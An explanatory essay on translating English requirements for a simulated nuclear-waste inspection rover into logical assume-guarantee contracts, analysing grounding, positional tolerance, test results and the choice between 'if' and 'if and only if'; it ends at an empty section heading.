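# Translating English requirements for mobile robots into logical contracts, and what the translation loses

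## The rover, its software and the two kinds of logic

Formal specification means describing what a system must do in a mathematical language, so that a computer can check the system against that description. Engineers use it for mobile robots that work where mistakes have serious consequences, such as in nuclear stores, on offshore platforms and on other planets. They nearly always start with a requirement, which states in ordinary language what the robot must do, and someone then has to translate it into a formula.

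Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, translate English requirements into logical contracts for a rover that inspects a store of nuclear waste. The rover's software is made up of nodes, which are programs that exchange messages with each other. The localisation node estimates where the rover is, and the navigation node gets it to where it should be. One requirement is that if the rover is told to move to (x, y) and the localisation node reports that the rover is at (x, y), then the navigation node will conclude that the rover is at (x, y).

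The sentence doesn't specify how close to (x, y) counts as being there, how soon navigation has to reach its conclusion, or what navigation should conclude about a robot that has wandered to (x, y) without any command. Whoever wrote the requirement would presumably accept some possible behaviours and reject others. The intent is the set of behaviours they would accept, whether or not it is written down. Whoever writes the formula has to settle the same questions, knowingly or not, and may settle them differently.

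### What a formula is for

People translate requirements into formulas because a formula can be used in ways that an English sentence can't. The most ambitious use is proof. A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that breaks the formula, while a theorem prover builds a mathematical argument, which can cover infinitely many cases at once. Testing takes less effort. A test engineer uses the formula as an exact description of a pass and runs the robot, or a simulator, on a finite number of cases. *Intent Formalization* (2026), a paper on specifications for code that AI agents write, points out that passing every test guarantees nothing about untested inputs. Finally, a tool can turn the formula into a monitor, a program that checks the robot as it runs and reports any violation of the formula. Monitors can stay in place after deployment, but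 they check only the current run and can't detect a fault before it occurs.

Proof by model checking is by far the most common method in the research literature. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers and found model checking in 130, monitoring (usually called runtime verification) in 24 and theorem proving in 18, with some papers using more than one.

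None of these techniques can detect that a formula misstates the English requirement. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) explain why in *claimcheck*, using the example of a program that sorts a list. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, since an empty list has no elements out of order, and a verifier will prove the program correct. The verifier sees only the code and the specification, so it cannot check the specification against the English request for a sorted list.

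Their benchmark includes 182 examples in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, in which the English and the formal contract disagree because someone deliberately altered one or the other. All 182 pass verification, which shows that verification can succeed despite a wrong constant, a missing condition or a slice taken from the wrong end of an array. The result doesn't estimate how often such errors go undetected in practice, because altered examples had to verify to be included in the underlying dataset.

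Careful teams have made the same kind of mistake by accident. IronFleet is a distributed system that was proved correct in Dafny. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports that its specification never required "exactly-once semantics", the property that a request takes effect once and not twice. The implementation had the property anyway, but the proof would not have caught the error if it hadn't.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) states the missing condition as an equation: the specification should allow exactly the behaviours that the requirement allows. If the code is wrong, a successful verification means the specification is unfaithful, because a faithful one would have exposed the error.

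NASA's systems engineering handbook uses "verification" for showing that a product meets each "shall" statement, and "validation" for showing that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. For a formula, verification means checking whether the robot meets it, and validation means checking whether it expresses what its author meant. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that contracts "still require validation against the actual requirements of the system". They later write that a formal specification "provides validation that the 'right' properties are being verified", but this holds only if someone has already validated the contracts against those requirements.

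### A rover in a simulated waste store

The rover in the case study is a Jackal, a small unmanned ground vehicle, and it exists only in the 3D robot simulator Gazebo. The team adapted the scene from *Simulating ionising radiation in gazebo for robotic nuclear inspection challenges*, by Wright, West and colleagues, who used simulation because researchers get so little access to buildings that hold radioactive material. The simulation has no battery to run down, and its sensors have no noise, so they return the same value every time at a given position.

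Thirteen waypoints, numbered 0 to 12, mark the store. Waypoint 0 is the door, which doubles as exit and decontamination zone, and the rover's job is to inspect the other twelve. At each one it takes a radiation reading, which its software sorts into green (below 120), orange (from 120 up to 250) or red (250 and above). Four requirements govern the mission as a whole:

- REQ1: The robot is to inspect every waypoint "as long as the radiation level at a waypoint is not high ('red')".
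- REQ2: The robot "only needs" to inspect each waypoint "at least once".
- REQ3: If the radiation at a waypoint is too high, the robot "will abandon the mission and return to the entry point".
- REQ4: Eventually the robot will have inspected all the waypoints, or the mission "will have terminated in failure, due to high levels of radiation".

Orange does not appear in any of them. REQ2 is also oddly worded, because "only needs" suggests that one inspection is enough, while "at least once" permits any number.

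The software runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), which despite its name is a framework for connecting programs, called nodes. Nodes publish messages to named channels, called topics, and subscribe to the topics they need. Another group had already built the rover simulation, and Luckcuck and colleagues added formal contracts and an autonomous agent to make the decisions. The full diagram of ROS nodes and topics was too crowded to reason about, so they merged the well-tested library nodes by hand into larger units, which produced a model with four units.

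| Node | What it stands for | What it receives | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | A standard ROS package for estimating position, with the motion sensing that feeds it | Readings from hardware sensors | The robot's estimated position, to Navigation |
| Navigation | The standard ROS path planner and the Jackal's velocity controller | The estimated position from Localisation; a command from the Agent | Whether the robot is at given coordinates, to the Agent |
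| Agent | The decision-making program, written outside ROS in the agent language Gwendolen | The arrival report from Navigation; the radiation colour and a confirmation of inspection from the Radiation Sensor; a map from coordinates to waypoint numbers | A command, either "move" to coordinates or "inspect" a waypoint, to Navigation and the Radiation Sensor |
| Radiation Sensor | The simulated sensor and the code that sorts its readings | A radiation measurement; the "inspect" command from the Agent | The colour and the confirmation, to the Agent |

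A normal leg of the mission goes round this loop once. The Agent issues a move command, Navigation drives the rover there and reports its arrival, the Agent commands an inspection, and the Radiation Sensor returns a colour and a confirmation. The Agent then picks the next waypoint or the door.

In this model the Agent never receives Localisation's estimate. Its only information about the rover's location comes from Navigation's report, so the arrival requirement matters more than its wording suggests. If Navigation reports arrival too early, the Agent will order an inspection in the wrong place, and if Navigation never reports it, the Agent has no basis for ordering an inspection at all.

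### First-order logic

First-order logic (FOL) builds its statements from predicates. A predicate is a statement with blanks, such as at(x, y), "the robot is at (x, y)", which becomes true or false once someone fills in the coordinates. The connectives ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and ¬ ("not") build larger formulas from predicates. For example, at(x, y) ∧ green holds when the robot is at (x, y) and the reading there is green.

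"If A then B", written A ⇒ B, has a weaker meaning in logic than in everyday English. It is false only when A is true and B is false. So red ⇒ returning, "if the reading is red, the rover is on its way back", is true of a rover that turns round at a red reading, but also of a rover that never meets a red reading, however it is programmed. Logicians call an if-then formula vacuously true when it is true merely because its first half is never true.

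"A if and only if B", written A ⇔ B, is stricter than "if … then" because both sides must be true or both must be false. The formula (r ≥ 250) ⇒ red rules out a missing red signal at a reading of 300. The formula red ⇔ (r ≥ 250) also rules out a red signal at a reading of 100. The arrival requirement uses "if … then" in English, but its formula uses ⇔.

Quantifiers let one formula cover many things. The universal quantifier ∀ means "for all", so ∀i inspected(i) holds when the rover has inspected every waypoint i. The existential quantifier ∃ means "there exists", so ∃i red(i) holds when at least one waypoint is red. A variant, ∃!, means "there exists exactly one". The rover's Localisation node has to satisfy a formula with ∃!, which requires it to output exactly one pair of coordinates (x, y) as the robot's position.

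### Temporal logic

A first-order formula, as the rover's contracts use it, describes one situation. It has no built-in way to express that the rover goes to the door after a red reading, or that it gets there at all. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed for checking programs in 1977, adds that. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, a recorded or imagined sequence of the robot's states, one after another. Four operators do most of the work:

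- G p, "always p", also written □p. G ¬collision: the rover never hits anything.
- F p, "eventually p", also written ◊p. F at_door: sooner or later the rover is at the door.
- X p, "next p". X moving: in the very next state, the rover is moving.
- p U q, "p until q". moving U at_door: the rover keeps moving until it is at the door, and it does get there.

They nest. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, checked a simulated Mars rover against formulas of the shape G(move_to_A ⇒ F believes_at_A). In words, whenever the agent in charge of the rover executes the action of moving to waypoint A, it will at some later point believe that it is at A. (Whether the rover is really there is a separate matter, and the formula doesn't touch it.)

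A "next" state presupposes that time comes in discrete steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* notes that computer scientists mostly use discrete models of time, while natural scientists and philosophers more often treat time as dense or continuous. A robot's wheels turn continuously, but a trace contains only the moments at which a program took a sample, so checking a formula against the trace cannot detect anything that happened between two samples.

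LTL does not measure elapsed time either, so a rover that reaches the door after a week satisfies F at_door. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time bounds to the operators. If the unit is seconds, F[0,60] at_door means that the rover is at the door within 60 seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the bounds and adds comparisons on numerical signals, so G[0,60] (r < 250) means that the radiation reading stays below 250 for the first minute. Temporal logics are the usual choice for stating what a robot should do. Azaiez and colleagues counted 90 papers that used one to express the properties under test, plus 21 that used a probabilistic version.

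### Contracts

Luckcuck and colleagues use both kinds of logic, at different levels. Each node gets a contract, which is a pair of first-order formulas. The assumption states what must be true of the node's inputs, and the guarantee states what will then be true of its outputs. A single temporal operator joins the two:

assumption(inputs) ⇒ ◊ guarantee(outputs)

If a node receives data that satisfy its assumption, it will eventually output data that satisfy its guarantee. The authors chose first-order logic because it is expressive and many engineers already know it. They added "eventually" because no program computes instantly and they had no exact timings to specify.

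The Radiation Sensor, for example, has the assumption 0 ≤ r, meaning that the reading is zero or higher. Its guarantee is that when the Agent commands an inspection of waypoint i, the node marks i as inspected and outputs the colour that matches the reading. If a broken detector delivers a reading of −5, the contract does not constrain the node's behaviour. Localisation, by contrast, has the assumption TRUE, so its guarantee applies whatever the sensors deliver.

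The approach grew out of earlier rover papers by overlapping teams. Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues wrote first-order assumptions and guarantees for the nodes of a planetary rover in *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (2019), and linked each assumption to its guarantee with "eventually". In December 2020, Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues named these pairs contracts in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* and published the first rules for chaining one node's contract to the next. A preprint with the nuclear-store rover followed in 2022, and the peer-reviewed version by Luckcuck and colleagues appeared online in the journal *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* on 5 August 2026.

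## Choosing what the symbols stand for

The arrival requirement contains the words "the Robot is at (x, y)". Someone has to decide whether the formula will have a predicate for those words, and which data in the robot will make it true or false, before a translator can connect anything with ∧ or ⇒. Engineers call this grounding, which means tying a symbol in a formula to the data or physical condition it stands for. A theorem prover doesn't need grounding. It treats at(x, y) as a name and applies the same rules of proof whatever the name stands for, so no proof will expose a mistake at this step, whether a person or a language model made it.

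### How a software graph becomes four nodes

The rover's contracts describe only the inputs and outputs of nodes, so a value that stays inside a node gets no symbol. Redrawing the boundaries between nodes therefore changes which values the formulas can include.

Luckcuck and colleagues begin with a graph of all the running nodes and their links, which the ROS tool rqt_graph draws automatically. They remove nodes that come from libraries with a good record, along with nodes that have no effect on the properties of interest. Then they merge related nodes into compound ones and add whatever runs outside ROS. For the rover, this produced the four nodes already described, with the path planner, move_base, inside Navigation. They had to add the Agent by hand, because it isn't a ROS node and so doesn't appear in rqt_graph. They call the procedure a heuristic, and their main condition is that the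 result "must still resemble the implementation of the ROS nodes".

After the merger, Navigation's internals include the planned path, the wheel speeds, and the distance at which move_base treats the robot as close enough to the goal to stop. The contract language allows a named constant for that distance, but none was declared, so the arrival guarantee has no symbol for "close enough".

### The rover's types

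The team writes its contracts in its own small language, the ROS Contract Language (RCL), which pairs first-order formulas with a list of the ROS topics they refer to. Every variable has a type, which specifies the values it can take. In the table, ℝ is the set of real numbers and ℕ is the set of natural numbers, including 0.

| Symbol | Type | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| position | ℝ × ℝ → true or false | Localisation estimates that the rover is at (x, y) |
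| at | ℝ × ℝ → true or false | Navigation has concluded that the rover is at (x, y) |
| wayP | ℝ × ℝ → ℕ | The number of the waypoint at (x, y) |
| command | move(ℝ, ℝ) or inspect(ℕ) | The Agent's order |
| radiationStatus | red, orange or green | The colour of the reading |
| inspected | ℕ → true or false | The rover has inspected waypoint i |
| sensors | the empty set | The hardware readings that Localisation uses |

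Position here is a function that takes any pair of coordinates and returns true or false. This type allows it to be true at two places at once, or nowhere, so Localisation has to guarantee, with ∃!, that exactly one pair makes it true. The team checked this guarantee by reading the code, and found that the node's message format has room for only one position at a time. Defining position as a pair of numbers would have made this check unnecessary.

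The type of wayP is too broad in a different way. A function on ℝ × ℝ gives a number to every point of the floor, including the points between waypoints. One of the Agent's guarantees describes the return to the exit as a move to some point whose number is 0. If ordinary floor also had the number 0, which a programmer might well choose as the default, a move to almost anywhere would count as a return to the exit. The intended function is evidently defined only at the 13 waypoints. The rule for reading commands uses the inverse of wayP to get coordinates from a number, which works only if no two points share a number. No function from the whole plane to the natural numbers can meet that condition, because there are more points than numbers.

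The last row of the table matters most for the arrival requirement. Because the sensor readings have an empty type, no formula can relate Localisation's output to anything it measured, so a node that always reported (0, 0) would fulfil its contract.

### From messages to variables

A type describes the values a symbol can take, but a ROS message still has to supply them. Luckcuck and colleagues give three rules for this.

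- Scalar: when the variable is a single value, such as an integer, one field of the message supplies it directly.
- Collection: when the variable's type is a list of constants, the value in the message picks out one of them. The text string "red" becomes the constant red.
- Function: when the variable is a function, the fields of the message fill its parameters. Two floating-point numbers become the x and y of at(x, y). If the message has more fields than the function has parameters, the rule takes the fields whose types match, in the order in which they appear.

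The Function rule supplies the parameters and leaves the truth value implicit. The monitors generated from the contracts treat a message carrying (3.2, 1.5) as making at(3.2, 1.5) true. The rule also doesn't distinguish x from y, because both are floating-point numbers. If a programmer lists y first in the message, the types still match, but the contract describes the store with its x and y coordinates swapped. The type ℝ × ℝ doesn't record the coordinates' units or frame of reference either. ROS programs often use several frames at once, and the standard code for testing arrival converts the goal into a shared "global" frame before comparing it with the robot's position.

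Collection leaves the developer to decide how to handle a string that isn't on the list. For the rover, the verification assumes that only the three colours occur, while the monitors treat any other string like red or orange. If a sensor program sent "Green" with a capital letter, the monitors would therefore treat it as a sign of danger, which is the safer mistake.

Commands fit none of these rules. The Agent's message contains the word "move" or "inspect" and a waypoint number, but the contract needs move(x, y) with coordinates. The team added a special rule that applies wayP in reverse to look up the coordinates. The x and y in a move command are therefore fixed map entries, while those in position are estimates that change as the rover drives.

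An RCL contract lists the ROS topics that its variables match, but nothing links the contract to the program automatically. The paper assumes that a mapping following these rules exists. In its full contracts, two variables share the name `position` but correspond to differently named message fields. Localisation's output corresponds to a field called `position`, and Navigation's input to one called `currentLoc`. The two fields may well hold the same numbers, but nothing in either contract ensures that they do.

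### Estimate, conclusion and true position

"The rover is there" can mean that the rover is physically there, that Localisation estimates it is there, or that Navigation has concluded it is there. The contracts have symbols for the estimate (position) and the conclusion (at), but not for the physical fact.

Suppose the wheels slip and Localisation places the rover a metre ahead of its true position. When the estimate reaches (x, y), Navigation reports arrival, as its contract requires. The Agent orders an inspection, and the Radiation Sensor takes a reading and assigns the correct colour to it. All four nodes have satisfied their contracts, but the store's records now contain a radiation level for a place the rover never visited.

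The English beside the formula uses "say" for Localisation's report of where the robot is and "conclude" for Navigation's, which keeps the reported position separate from the actual one. Other descriptions blur this distinction, which suggests that it is hard to maintain. The gloss for the output `at` is "Robot's position". For testing, the guarantee is restated as ending with the rover having "successfully arrived at its destination", and in the 2022 preprint the robot "is actually at (x, y)" after Navigation reports a location. These wordings differ in meaning, and only the one with "conclude" matches the formula.

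Notation can make the difference between where a robot is and where it believes it is harder to overlook. In the Curiosity formulas, Cardoso and colleagues wrote the rover's belief that it is at A as `B_rover(at(A))`, with a separate operator `B` for beliefs. The nuclear-store contracts use first-order logic without such an operator, so only the names `position` and `at` mark the distinction. Both have the same type, so a type checker would not catch someone swapping them.

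The paper argues that Localisation's contract needn't promise more, because the node wraps a well-established package and it is enough to know that it outputs what it "believes to be the robot's position". That is a fair reason not to verify the package again, but it leaves the accuracy of the estimate outside the contracts, dependent on the package's reputation. For a regulator, the paper suggests that one could drive a physical robot around a safe test area and check that its estimates settle within a set time to one value, or to values close enough together. This would test whether the estimates agree with one another, but they could agree and still be wrong.

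### What exact equality does to the requirement

The left-hand side of the arrival guarantee reads:

command = move(x, y) ∧ position(x, y) = TRUE

The same x and y occur in both halves of the condition, so it holds only if the estimate equals the commanded coordinates exactly. If the command is 4 metres and the estimate is 4.0001 metres, the condition is false.

For real numbers, a continuously varying estimate has probability zero of equalling one given point. A computer's 64-bit floating-point format can represent only finitely many numbers, but between 4 and 8 metres neighbouring values are less than a millionth of a nanometre apart. A square of floor 50 cm across, with both coordinates in that range, therefore contains roughly 3 × 10²⁹ distinct coordinate pairs. A rover that stopped at random in that square would match its goal exactly about once in that many attempts.

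If the guarantee is an "if … then", a condition that never holds makes it vacuously true. Navigation would satisfy it even if it never reported arrival or reported nonsense. A test engineer could run the rover for a year, see no violation, and might wrongly conclude that Navigation works. Some tools check for vacuous truth. The printed formula uses ⇔, so exact equality causes the opposite problem, because Navigation must not report arrival when the left side is false.

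When English speakers say that someone is at the door, they mean near enough for the purpose, and they leave the listener to work out how near that is. The translation used the letters x and y twice, and so replaced this loose relation with equality, the strictest one available, without any visible decision to do so.

An earlier rover from some of the same authors avoided the problem by using a grid. In the 2020 paper that introduced the contracts, Cardoso and colleagues had the rover inspect targets on a 2D grid map, and a component called Detection output the rover's current location as a grid point. Two grid points are either the same or different, so it makes sense to test them for equality. There is still a tolerance, equal to the size of a grid cell, and whoever drew the grid chose it.

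### The navigation experiment

Luckcuck and colleagues tested Navigation's contract in the Gazebo simulation of the store. They wrote a small agent that picked a location with Java's random number generator, drove there and stopped. If the location was inaccessible, such as inside a tank or a pillar, the agent picked again. After each run, the team compared the goal with the robot's actual position, as Gazebo reported it.

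| Result of 47 runs | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|
| Mean | 21.4 cm |
| Best | 8 cm |
| Worst | 43 cm |
| Standard deviation, as reported | 4 mm |

Under exact equality, every run missed the goal. The authors saw that they had to decide whether an error of 21 cm counts as having "arrived at its destination". They had configured move_base with a tolerance of 25 cm "in the x and y coordinates", so they concluded that the node meets its contract.

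That conclusion holds for the average run but not for the worst one, which missed the goal by 43 cm. On the most lenient reading, the tolerance applies to each axis separately, so the rover may be up to 25 cm off in both x and y. Its greatest permitted distance from the goal is then the diagonal of a 25 cm square, 25 × √2, or about 35 cm. The paper doesn't make this calculation, but it shows that a 43 cm miss is outside the tolerance in any direction. The guarantee begins with "for all x, y", so a single run outside the tolerance is a counterexample, however good the mean.

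ROS's own code is probably stricter still. The documentation for its standard local planner, the part that steers the robot along the path, applies the tolerance to "the x & y distance", which could mean either reading. But the code in *goal_functions.cpp* (Marder-Eppstein, 2009) compares the tolerance with the straight-line distance to the goal, so the permitted region is a circle of radius 25 cm. (A comment in the code wrongly says that the distance function returns the squared distance. If it did, the 43 cm run would have passed, because 0.43² is about 0.18 and the limit is 0.25.) The paper doesn't name the rover's local planner, but move_base in ROS uses one from the package containing this code by default. A popular alternative also uses a circle. ROS's *teb_local_planner::TebConfig::GoalTolerance Struct Reference* defines the same parameter as the "allowed final euclidean distance to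 the goal position".

The reported standard deviation of 4 mm can't be right either. The worst run lies 21.6 cm above the mean and the best 13.4 cm below it. Even if the other 45 runs had all ended at the same distance (about 21.2 cm, to give the reported mean), those two runs alone would force a standard deviation of about 3.7 cm. "4 mm" is most likely a slip for 4 cm. The paper's observation that the rover nearly always stops about 21 cm away still largely holds, because a standard deviation of 4 cm leaves a spread of less than 3 cm among the other 45 runs. A planner that stops driving once it is within its tolerance would also be expected to produce a cluster just inside 25 cm.

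How a run could end 43 cm out is less clear, and the paper doesn't discuss it. The planner may have aborted, as move_base sometimes does, or it may have stopped because the robot's estimated position was within tolerance, though the estimate was wrong. ROS also has an option, off by default, that lets a robot turn on the spot to its final heading once it has come within tolerance, even if it drifts back out while turning. In *How does the local planner determine when the goal is reached?*, a question on a ROS forum, a student with a simulated robot and noisy odometry describes move_base reporting success with the estimated position 1 to 3 cm outside the tolerance. This is a single anecdote, and the discrepancy is far smaller than 18 cm.

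The experiment has a more basic weakness as evidence for the contract, because it compared the goal with the robot's true position, while the contract relates Localisation's estimate to Navigation's conclusion. A Navigation node that parked within 8 cm of every goal but never reported arrival would have done very well in these runs, yet the Agent would have waited for ever. A node that satisfied the contract perfectly could still have stopped a metre from every goal if Localisation's estimate was wrong. To test the contract, the team would also have had to record the estimate and the arrival report. What they measured is arguably closer to what the operator of a nuclear store cares about, but nobody wrote it down as a requirement.

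### A predicate with a tolerance

The repair is to give the estimate its own variables and say how far it may lie from the goal. Let ε be the tolerance in metres, and define:

near(x, y) = ∃x′, y′ ∈ ℝ • position(x′, y′) ∧ (x − x′)² + (y − y′)² ≤ ε²

In words, the estimated position is within ε of (x, y). The "if … then" version of the guarantee becomes:

∀x, y ∈ ℝ • (command = move(x, y) ∧ near(x, y)) ⇒ at(x, y)

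With ε = 0.25, an estimated position 21 cm from the goal makes the condition true, and a Navigation node that then sends no message breaks its contract.

The new formula also specifies which coordinates Navigation should report. Under the old formula, this didn't matter because exact equality made the goal and the estimate the same pair. Now they can differ, and at(x, y) refers to the goal. The Agent needs the goal's coordinates because it looks up the reported pair in wayP to find out which waypoint it has reached. If Navigation published its estimate instead, as the gloss "Robot's position" suggests, the lookup would fail when the robot was 21 cm from a waypoint.

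Someone still has to choose ε, and the planner's configuration file is a poor basis for the choice because it records what the robot does, not what the inspection needs. If a small radioactive source is one metre from a waypoint and its radiation level falls with the square of the distance, a rover at the waypoint might read 180, which is orange, while a rover 25 cm further from the source would read about 115, which is green. An inspector who cared about that difference would want a smaller ε, or waypoints closer to the waste.

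Distance may not be enough to define arrival, either. Marder-Eppstein's code reports that the robot has reached its goal only if it is within the distance tolerance, faces the right way to within a second tolerance, and has practically stopped. The contract's at(x, y) leaves out heading and speed, so it would be true of a rover rolling backwards past the waypoint. In Nav2, the navigation software for the newer ROS 2, the *adaptive tolerance goal checker* uses two distance tolerances, set to 10 cm and 25 cm in its example configuration. It accepts the larger one only after the robot has stopped or ceased to get closer for a number of consecutive control cycles, 15 by default. Arrival under that definition depends on the robot's recent history, so no predicate on the current position alone can express it.

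To cover the rover's actual position, the contracts need another symbol, say actual(x, y), and a stronger guarantee from Localisation that the estimate is never more than δ from the actual position. If the estimate is within ε of the goal, the rover itself is then within ε + δ of it. If the planner did stop with its estimate inside a 25 cm circle on the experiment's worst run, and the rover didn't move afterwards, the estimate was at least 18 cm out, so δ would have to be at least that large. Grounding actual(x, y) is easy in Gazebo because the simulator stores the robot's exact position. In a real store, no ROS message contains the actual position, so a monitor would need an independent measurement, such as one from a wall camera that tracks the rover.

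## The arrival requirement: "if" against "if and only if"

The arrival sentence translates almost phrase by phrase into the rover's symbols. Points are exact here, with no tolerance, and at(x, y) is short for at(x, y) = TRUE.

| English | Formula |
|---|---|
| (x, y), with no particular point named | ∀x, y ∈ ℝ |
| "the Robot is told to move to (x, y)" | command = move(x, y) |
| "and" | ∧ |
| "the Localisation node says that the Robot is at (x, y)" | position(x, y) |
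| "Navigation will conclude that it is at (x, y)" | at(x, y) |
| "If … then" | ⇔ |

Put together, these rows give the guarantee that Luckcuck and colleagues published for Navigation:

∀x, y ∈ ℝ • (command = move(x, y) ∧ position(x, y)) ⇔ at(x, y)

In the last row of the table, the English has only "if … then", but the formula has ⇔. The ⇔ also appears in the summary of the contract, the full listing and a worked derivation, so it is not a misprint. The team again uses a plain "if" when it explains what its navigation experiment tested. The Agent's three guarantees and the Radiation Sensor's single one are "if" sentences too, and the main connective in all four is ⇒. A reader with only the English could not have predicted that Navigation's "if" would become ⇔.

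### Eight situations

For any one point, there are eight combinations of whether the rover has been told to go there, whether Localisation places it there, and whether Navigation concludes that it is there.

| Told to go there | Localised there | Concludes it is there | Situation | One-way (⇒) | Two-way (⇔) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Normal arrival | allowed | allowed |
| yes | yes | no | Missed arrival | forbidden | forbidden |
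| yes | no | yes | Premature report | allowed | forbidden |
| yes | no | no | Still on the way | allowed | allowed |
| no | yes | yes | True report, no command | allowed | forbidden |
| no | yes | no | No report, no command | allowed | allowed |
| no | no | yes | False report, no command | allowed | forbidden |
| no | no | no | Elsewhere, no report | allowed | allowed |

The one-way reading forbids only the missed arrival. The two-way reading also forbids three kinds of report: a premature one, a false one, and a true one from a rover that nobody sent there. Nobody wants the first two, but the third looks harmless. ⇔ forbids it only because the left-hand side requires both the command and the position, so at(x, y) has to be false if either is missing.

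### The node that always answers yes

A Navigation node that reported arrival for every point, wherever the robot was, would satisfy the one-way guarantee, because it could never miss an arrival. A version that fits the ROS messages better would copy the coordinates from each move command straight into its arrival report.

With this copying node, the rover doesn't have to leave the door. The Agent commands a move to waypoint 1, and Navigation reports arrival at once. The Agent then orders an inspection, and the Radiation Sensor takes a reading at the door, marks waypoint 1 as inspected and outputs a colour, presumably green. After twelve rounds, the store is recorded as fully inspected.

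The node that reports that the rover is at every point causes a different failure. The Agent must order an inspection of any uninspected waypoint the rover is at, so it would have to order all twelve inspections at once, but it can send only one command at a time.

Tests may not catch either node. *Automatic Creation of Acceptance Tests by Extracting Conditionals from Requirements* (2022) describes a tool that derives tests from "if" sentences. The tool has two variants because engineers disagree about what such sentences mean. The variant that reads "if" as ⇒ generates only positive tests. For the rover, a positive test would put it at the commanded point and check that Navigation reports arrival, and both nodes would pass. The 47 simulated runs had a similar gap, since none covered what Navigation reports when there is no move command.

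The two-way guarantee rules out both nodes, but it also rules out one that behaves sensibly. Suppose a rover is exactly on waypoint 4 while it carries out inspect(4). Because inspect(4) isn't a move command, the left-hand side is false for every point, and Navigation must report that the rover is not at waypoint 4.

This affects the Agent's first guarantee, which is that if the rover is at waypoint i, has inspected it and found no dangerous radiation, the Agent will send it to the next waypoint. Just after the rover inspects waypoint 4, the latest command is still `inspect(4)`, so `at` is false for every waypoint and the guarantee for moving on to waypoint 5 doesn't apply. The real Agent program avoids this problem because a single plan covers the arrival, the inspection and the move to the next waypoint, without checking the arrival report again.

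### Why people hear "only if"

Linguists call the step from "if" to "if and only if" conditional perfection. The classic example, from a 1971 paper by Geis and Zwicky, is "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars". Listeners tend to infer that they won't get the money if they don't mow the lawn.

The word "if" doesn't carry this meaning by itself. "If John quits, he will be replaced" leaves open that the company may replace John anyway. According to *Conditional Strengthening* (von Fintel, 2001), even the lawn sentence reliably conveys only that the payment isn't unconditional, so cleaning the garage might also earn it. For the arrival requirement, this weaker inference excludes a node that always answers yes, since stating a condition would be pointless if the report came regardless, but it doesn't exclude every false report.

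Listeners infer the full "only if" when they can assume that the speaker would have mentioned any other sufficient condition, according to an account that von Fintel takes from the linguist Cornulier. For example, a notice on public transport allows people to use a seat if they are disabled or over 70. Passengers take the list as complete because whoever wrote the notice knows the rules and won't be there to add to them. A requirements document is rather like that notice, so engineers have some excuse for reading its "ifs" as complete lists too.

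Experiments suggest that this assumption is less dependable than the theory implies. Cariani and Rips, in *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, ran seven, with about 32 students in each. In a typical item, a character named Mary says that if John understood Chapter 5, he did well on a test. Asking Mary for all the ways John could have done well did not reliably make students read her "if" as "if and only if", even when they learned that she knew all the ways and was willing to share them. They reliably read it that way only when Mary added that this was the only way, or that she was listing all of them.

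But many people draw the inference without any such prompt. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* reports that, given an abstract sentence of the form "if p then q", typically about 55% of reasoners infer "not q" from "not p", and about 75% infer "p" from "q". Both inferences are valid for ⇔ but not for ⇒.

Professionals are no more united. Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, showed 104 people who work with requirements 12 conditional sentences and asked what happens if the condition does not occur. In 51% of the answers the sentence left this undefined, which is the one-way reading. In 46.9% the consequence did not occur either, which is the two-way reading. (The remaining 2.1% said that it occurred nevertheless, an option the researchers had included to catch careless reading.)

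Experience made no detectable difference to this split, and familiarity with the subject made only a small one. The two-way reading was more common, at 54.3%, for sentences about an automatic car door, which everyone could picture, while the one-way reading was more common, at 53.1%, for sentences about aerospace systems.

The German word for "if" probably doesn't explain the respondents' answers, although about 94% of them worked in Germany and a similar share were not native speakers of English. *Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives* reports experiments in which German speakers did not consistently take "wenn" to mean "if and only if". The respondents were a convenience sample, so the percentages may not hold for robot engineers elsewhere. They do show that a translator can't rely on a shared understanding of "if" among practitioners to decide which meaning a requirement has.

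### The case for each reading

⇒ is more faithful to the text, because the author wrote "if" and anything that ⇔ adds comes from the translator. The one-way reading also leaves room for further requirements. *Conditional Perfection*, a short linguistics paper, shows how a second "if" cancels the "only" that listeners may have heard in the first: "If you work hard you'll succeed. And if you're lucky you'll also succeed."

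Requirements documents grow as people add to them. Suppose someone later adds a wall camera and the requirement that if the camera sees the rover at (x, y), Navigation will conclude that the rover is there. The two requirements are compatible if the arrival requirement is translated with ⇒, but with ⇔ they conflict as soon as the camera sees the rover at a place where nobody sent it.

The argument for ⇔ is that the Agent does not have access to Localisation's estimate, so when it receives at(x, y) it has to infer from the report that the rover is there. That inference is valid with ⇔, but with ⇒ it is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, and the guarantee does not justify the Agent's conclusion.

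An engineer may therefore add the converse on purpose, to rule out false reports of arrival. These are harder to notice than a missed arrival, which holds up the mission. The two-way formula also prevents Navigation from reporting two places at once, because a move command names only one destination.

For this robot the second argument seems stronger, since a report of arrival is useless to the Agent if Navigation can send it from anywhere. But it doesn't justify the whole of ⇔. To rule out reports from places where Localisation doesn't put the rover, it is enough to keep the one-way guarantee and add

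∀x, y ∈ ℝ • at(x, y) ⇒ position(x, y)

The pair forbids missed arrivals, premature reports and false reports, and it permits a true report without a command.

That permission brings back a problem that ⇔ had solved. On its way to waypoint 7, the rover might cross waypoint 9, which it hasn't inspected yet. If Navigation truthfully reports that the rover is at 9, the Agent's second guarantee requires the Agent to order an inspection there mid-journey. ⇔ prevents this because Navigation can't report waypoint 9 when the command was to go to 7, even though the command doesn't determine where the rover is.

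### Being there and having arrived

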